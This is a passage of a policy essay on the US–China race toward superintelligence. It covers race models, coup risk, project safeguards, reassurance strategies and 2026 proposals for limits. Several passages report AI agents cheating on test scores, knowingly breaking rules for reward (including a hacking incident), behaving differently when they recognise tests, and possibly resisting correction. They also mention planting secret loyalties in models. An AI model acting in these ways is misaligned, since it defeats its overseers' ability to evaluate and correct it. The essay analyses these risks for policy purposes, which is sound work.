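Even a leader willing to pause might not have enough time. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. If the work is equally likely to take any length of time up to five years, a six-month pause has a 10 percent chance of being long enough, and a two-year pause a 40 percent chance.

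Aschenbrenner is more optimistic because he expects AI to do most of the alignment research. People would first align models that are only somewhat better than humans, then use millions of copies of those models to work out how to align the next generation. If the copies worked ten times as fast as people, they could do five years of research in six months. But the project would have to trust those copies first, and some AI agents already cheat when researchers ask them to improve a model's test scores.

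### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. With probability *s* the AI works as intended, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

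Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The team in second place could draw level by cutting its safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to it on average, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its own safety, without tempting the second team to cut corners, until

*s* = Δ / *e*

or until it reaches complete safety. This is Aschenbrenner's argument in its simplest form, since a longer lead buys more safety. A lead of 0.3 gives a 30 percent chance of success at an enmity of 1, and 60 percent at an enmity of 0.5.

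Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
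| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk because teams will gamble more to stop a rival they hate. Adding teams usually raises it too, since more of them are competing for the same prize. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

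Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or level with a rival, has a reason to gamble, and teams in the model often find out that the race is close. The leader in the earlier example could use better information to spend more on safety because it really was likely to be well ahead.

The model gives limited support for merging the American companies. If all five teams know each other's capabilities, merging them into two lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent at an enmity of 0.5. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a hostile one between two national projects and raises enmity to 1, the risk stays at 67 percent.

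These percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions and aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI built determines the whole outcome, that all teams feel the same enmity towards each other, and that each team calculates which safety level serves it best. The teams can't steal from each other or make agreements. Any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a low enough score, so in effect they assume that extra time solves the safety problem.

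### Losing control and the record so far

Katzke and Futerman define loss of control as losing the ability to meaningfully constrain what an AI system does, even if it acts in ways nobody intended. The system doesn't have to be conscious or hostile. Developers reward a model for its behaviour but mostly can't see the reasons behind it, so a model that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. A capable system might also resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and when nobody can switch the system off.

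A race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead is more likely to become decisive if AI improves extremely fast, but that researchers would then also have the least time to develop ways to control it.

Developers don't fully control even the models they have now. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute on security incidents in the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. One incident involved OpenAI's agents and the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues also find, partly from OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

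These systems were far short of superintelligence, and people noticed the incidents. Nobody can tell from them how often controls fail, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed. The finding about tests is the bigger problem for the argument that a lead improves safety. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, six more months of testing may mostly produce false confidence.

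### One project, fewer checks

If the leader does keep control of its AI, a small number of people will have that control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Today *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could weaken this check in three ways:

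- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people trust and use.
- A few officials could keep the best AI for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves.

Forethought considers heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that a coup could succeed in an established democracy.

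Merging the companies into a single project would make exclusive access to the most advanced models more likely. Today a company that helped to plan a coup would face competitors with similar models, but a single project would have no domestic competitor at its level. Secrecy would also keep Congress, the courts and the press from seeing what the project's models could do. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would give the people in charge of it a similar advantage over other Americans. They think the superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. There might not be enough time during a race to work out how to do that.

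Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence will concentrate power, but thinks it would be more dangerous under companies' control than under the government's. He argues that a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He points out that the laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested, while American courts, laws and military traditions have lasted for centuries. He also argues against relying on several companies to keep one another in check, since nobody controls nuclear weapons that way.

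His point about employees applies to the government too. Officers who refuse illegal orders protect a democracy only while its leaders need them, and a national project might make them unnecessary.

Suppose, for illustration, that the head of any AI project has a 2 percent chance of attempting a coup. The chance of at least one attempt is then 2 percent with a single project and almost 10 percent with five companies. But if the single project's attempt always succeeds, while with five companies the others help to stop four out of five attempts, the chance of a successful coup is about 2 percent either way. Whether a merger is safer therefore depends heavily on whether other companies would be able and willing to resist.

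Foreign partners could provide another check. *Situational Awareness* suggests a pact like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. But a partner that can't stop the system from running would have to rely on the country that controls it to keep its promise.

### How to build a project that can stop

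*America's Superintelligence Project* accepts that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this much power. It calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The nuclear model fits that aim poorly, because the American president alone can order a launch. A similar arrangement for AI could stop a rogue officer, but it would leave the president unchecked.

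Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan for safeguards inside a centralised project, though she takes no position on whether there should be such a project. In her plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can. A designated colleague who had no contact with the model would carry out the order, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the stop within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The President could also order a stop.

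A warning would travel through an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff with less urgent concerns could use a formal dissent process, in which someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous.

The project would also have to stop at planned checkpoints: before and after the main training, before its own staff used the model, and before the model got access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that it was safe to continue. A civilian-led board of technical experts would have to approve the case by more than a simple majority.

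The closest precedent for the board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President appoints and the Senate confirms up to five members, no more than three of whom can belong to one party. But that board can only make recommendations about nuclear weapons facilities, while Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the AI board's decisions binding. Internal auditors would check that the project followed its rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe without having to decide whether to accept it.

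This plan would need a substantial lead. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses. Pauses averaging six weeks at each of the four checkpoints would use up 5.5 months of a 6.5-month lead on a single model.

The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves decisions about the model's strategic use to others, partly to limit the board's power, and treats the wider concentration of power as outside her paper's scope. The board could therefore approve an obedient model that a president then used against political opponents.

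Davidson and colleagues address that danger more directly. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A crash programme would make some of these recommendations difficult to follow. Strict security limits how many people can access the best model, and merging all the leading companies leaves only one supplier. Separate companies under close supervision would fit the recommendations better, but would lose the pooled compute that a merger offers.

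Whichever arrangement Congress chose, it would have to create the safeguards early, because the leaders of a project that already had superintelligence might be able to refuse them.

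## Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

Chinese leaders would also want to know whether anything could restrain a successful American project. Whether they attacked it, raced against it or did neither would depend on what they expected the United States to do with a decisive advantage. If Washington could convince them that it would leave their government and territory alone, they would have much less reason to attack or race.

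Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would commit to not threatening the survival of other countries, even if its AI made that easy. It could still grow richer and defend its allies. They argue that restraint would benefit the United States, because a preventive war would badly damage even the winner. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

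A state planning to dominate everyone would make the same promise as an honest one, and it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable. China could therefore rely on the promise only if the leader could not break it or would face severe consequences for doing so.

### Making a promise expensive to break

Political scientists call an action a costly signal if its cost reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost:

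| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty and would lose credibility by attacking |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | A government pays for research into making AI follow rules |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | A state keeps paying to run a base in a country it has promised to defend |
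| Reducible | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | A state puts its chips in a foreign country that can seize them |

Sunk and installment costs do little to restrain an aggressive state. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an American government that has already spent 30 on a signal. It ends up with 70 if it breaks its promise and −30 if it keeps it. Breaking the promise is still worth 100 more, so the spending doesn't affect its choice. If the government instead loses 30 only when it breaks the promise, it gets 70 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so it still breaks it. The penalty would have to be at least 100 for the government to keep its promise.

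When a state ties its hands with a promise, the penalty for breaking it is mostly damage to the state's reputation. American voters might not mind a broken promise to China if the United States gained from it, and other governments might no longer be strong enough to punish a dominant state. A reducible cost avoids this problem because the state has already handed something over. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States then attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

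To maintain this arrangement, the United States would have to keep adding chips abroad. If it put 30 percent of its AI compute abroad and its total then grew 3.3-fold a year, as the largest sites have, the original chips would make up 9 percent of the total after a year and less than 3 percent after two. An aggressive United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and its main rival at once. The host could also try to copy the models on those chips, which would threaten the security that a crash programme needs.

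### Removing the option

The United States could go further and make itself unable to destroy a rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version is an AI model that cannot design weapons for a disarming strike, or always refuses to. Another is an "active shield", a weapon that works only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a lock that would disable a missile if it entered the rival's airspace.

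A guarantee that China could fully verify would solve the problem, but nobody yet knows how to provide one. Users regularly get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. A model that refuses to design weapons might still invent a sensor that engineers then use in a weapon, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse.

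Locked weapons have similar weaknesses. Chinese inspectors would have to check that most of the American arsenal had the locks and that no factory was making missiles without them. A missile that can't enter Chinese airspace is also useless for retaliating against China, so the United States would give up part of its deterrent.

### When power and leaders change

Any American promise would have to bind a country far stronger than the one that made it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A $1 trillion forfeit for breaking the promise would be about 3 percent of American annual output today, but only about a third of 1 percent if AI made the economy ten times as large. America's behaviour now is also weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody could hurt it.

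They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. New leaders may have different aims, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but it left the agreement in 2018 under a different president. Beijing could reasonably expect an American promise about AI to be just as fragile.

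Laws are harder to reverse than a president's word, so Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations. The wording would matter a great deal, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, while an AI-enabled attack might be over in hours and involve no troops. Patell and Guest also propose ending the secretary of defense's power to restrict information about secret AI-derived weapons to a few members and staff of congressional committees. Either reform could backfire by convincing Beijing that such weapons were on the way.

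### Why uncertainty helps

Restraint is hardest if China is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think a believable promise might then require technical breakthroughs as well as a major policy effort. But Chinese leaders may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. In a simple version of the authors' model, China attacks if

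chance of being overthrown × harm of being overthrown > cost of war

Suppose being overthrown is five times as bad for Chinese leaders as a war, so that China attacks if the chance of overthrow is above 20 percent. If an American advantage is certain, the United States must convince them that it is no more than 20 percent likely to use that advantage against them. Now suppose they see a 50 percent chance that dominance is possible and a 60 percent chance that the United States would achieve it if so. They would then hold back even if they thought the United States was 65 percent likely to use its dominance against them, because the overall chance of overthrow would be just under 20 percent.

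Doubts about how long the lead would last also make rivals easier to reassure. If China expects to catch up in two years, the promise needs to hold only that long, which could fall within a single presidency.

A crash programme would remove these doubts as it succeeded, just when the promise mattered most, but American officials could remove them much earlier by what they said. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though he concedes that companies have strong reasons to oversell it and more influence than the government over what people believe. The government would have a similar problem, because it could hardly justify asking Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars by saying that AGI would be decisive while assuring Beijing that it probably wouldn't be.

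### Living with a rival's lead

The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, relies much less on trust. It combines a more resilient AI industry with defences against AI-enabled weapons, and is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It draws on developments that stabilised the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry.

Rideout doesn't require China's cooperation, which is its main advantage over restraint. A country that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to attack or to rush. But American defences would mostly reassure Americans unless China built comparable ones. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter that a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that might reassure a rival. Companies may also refuse to pay for resilience that makes them less efficient. The strategy fails if one side's AI produces new weapons faster than the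 other side can build defences.

Resilient Equilibrium, which Michael Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would require more of China. The American and Chinese governments could promise not to attack each other's AI and work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare the whole of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

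This would reassure both sides only if China made the same promise, believed the American one, and stayed reasonably close in AI. A successful American crash programme would rule out the last condition by leaving China decisively behind.

Another way to calm the race is to show that finishing first is worth less than people think. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents and misuse to become a normal part of using AI. A country that limits the harm well could overtake one that reached AGI earlier. Suppose AI is worth 10 units a year to each country, but the leader loses 4 units a year to accidents and the follower only 2. If the follower starts 6.5 months later, then 26 months after the leader started, the follower's total net gain overtakes the leader's.

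Jackson's strategy also works without Chinese cooperation. If Chinese leaders came to share this view, they would value being first less, which makes a trust dilemma more likely than a prisoner's dilemma. The argument fails if the first country to reach AGI can stop others from competing. A careless rival's accidents could also harm a careful country if they spread through shared networks and supply chains.

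### What an agreement could check

The two countries could agree to limit what they build rather than rely on promises about how they would use AI. Patell and Guest explain that China would have to verify both that the American systems it knows about are within the limits and that there are no others. Checking the known systems requires access to them, while ruling out secret ones may require tracking most of America's compute.

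| Limit on | What a rival could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and the number at declared sites | Smuggle chips or hide a site |
| Power | Substations, cooling equipment and new construction, by satellite | Spread the work over ordinary data centres |
| Large training runs | How long the chips ran and, with inspectors inside, what they were doing | Split up the run or disguise it as customer service |
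| Small training runs | Very little | Use a few thousand rented chips |
| Algorithms | Almost nothing without seeing the code | Keep the method secret |

Past arms control mostly covered things that states could observe. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were harder to detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on this precedent to question a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

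A cap on large training runs would also miss a lot of AI training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The largest run up to mid-2025 took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, by Berg and Ho's figures. Roughly 30,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so even Huawei's site at Horinger would have room for two such runs at once. Better methods would also weaken a fixed cap over time. If they halve the compute needed every eight months, a run after two years can achieve as much as one eight times larger could at the start.

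Inspectors inside the data centres could learn more, but they might learn more than the state is willing to reveal. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look nearly the same and are used throughout the economy. States accept inspections of nuclear power plants partly because the plants reveal little about their armed forces. To check an AI model, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the state uses it, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

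Vaynman and Volpe think governments can make military technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart. The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would require special hardware or watermarks, which might make military AI easier to recognise too.

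That could help limit AI in drones or missiles, but it would do much less to limit a crash programme, whose main product would be a general model that can research almost anything. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public, but a country running a secret crash programme would be trying to get ahead of the others and hide its breakthroughs.

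### Proposals to slow down in late 2026

Most of the recent proposals for limits have come from the companies that are racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan:

1. Outside evaluators work permanently inside each leading company, with access similar to an employee's.
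2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with China.

The agreement with China that Amodei proposes could go as far as a full pause, but might start with only a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. He also wants tighter chip controls and better protection against copying, so that China can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. These measures make the plan safer for the United States but less attractive to China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

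Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also see a longer American lead as a source of leverage. They want the government to support better verification technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. But leverage would produce a deal only if Washington were willing to give up some of it, and the longer lead would frighten Beijing in the meantime.

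The heads of rival companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, according to *The New Indian Express*. But neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed it. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* newspaper described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance.

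#### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models.

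A ceiling of this kind could reassure China more than a speed limit would. Holding both countries to the same reduced speed would keep the leader ahead, whereas a ceiling would let the follower catch up, provided that the ceiling didn't rise before the follower reached it. Advocates of racing would dislike the ceiling for the same reason.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores on a logarithmic scale of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to more than 45 percent. Pachocki argues that these small gains brought entirely new abilities,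 including the recent advances in mathematics and cybersecurity.

Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and this can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

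| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. He would instead combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

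According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare across companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. But Kaplan's alternatives are harder to use between rival states, because most require someone to work inside the other side's laboratories.

OpenAI's proposal is still far from an agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, and that the company did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. To work internationally, the plan would need Chinese laboratories to report honest scores on a shared test and stop when they reached the limit. The plan would fail if a laboratory kept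 its best model secret.

The companies have already delayed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead. These delays show China that the companies will give something up now, but they don't bind the companies or the American government later.

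#### Britain's Manchester Compact

Of these plans, only Britain's has government backing and a date. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals.

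The compact would require Beijing and Washington to let independent experts examine their leading developers. The most likely failure is a general statement that both can sign without allowing these examinations, since G20 declarations aren't legally binding. Even a strong version might do little to reassure China about an American lead, because none of the four aims limits how far ahead one country may get or how its government may use AI against another.

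Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait until then to act.
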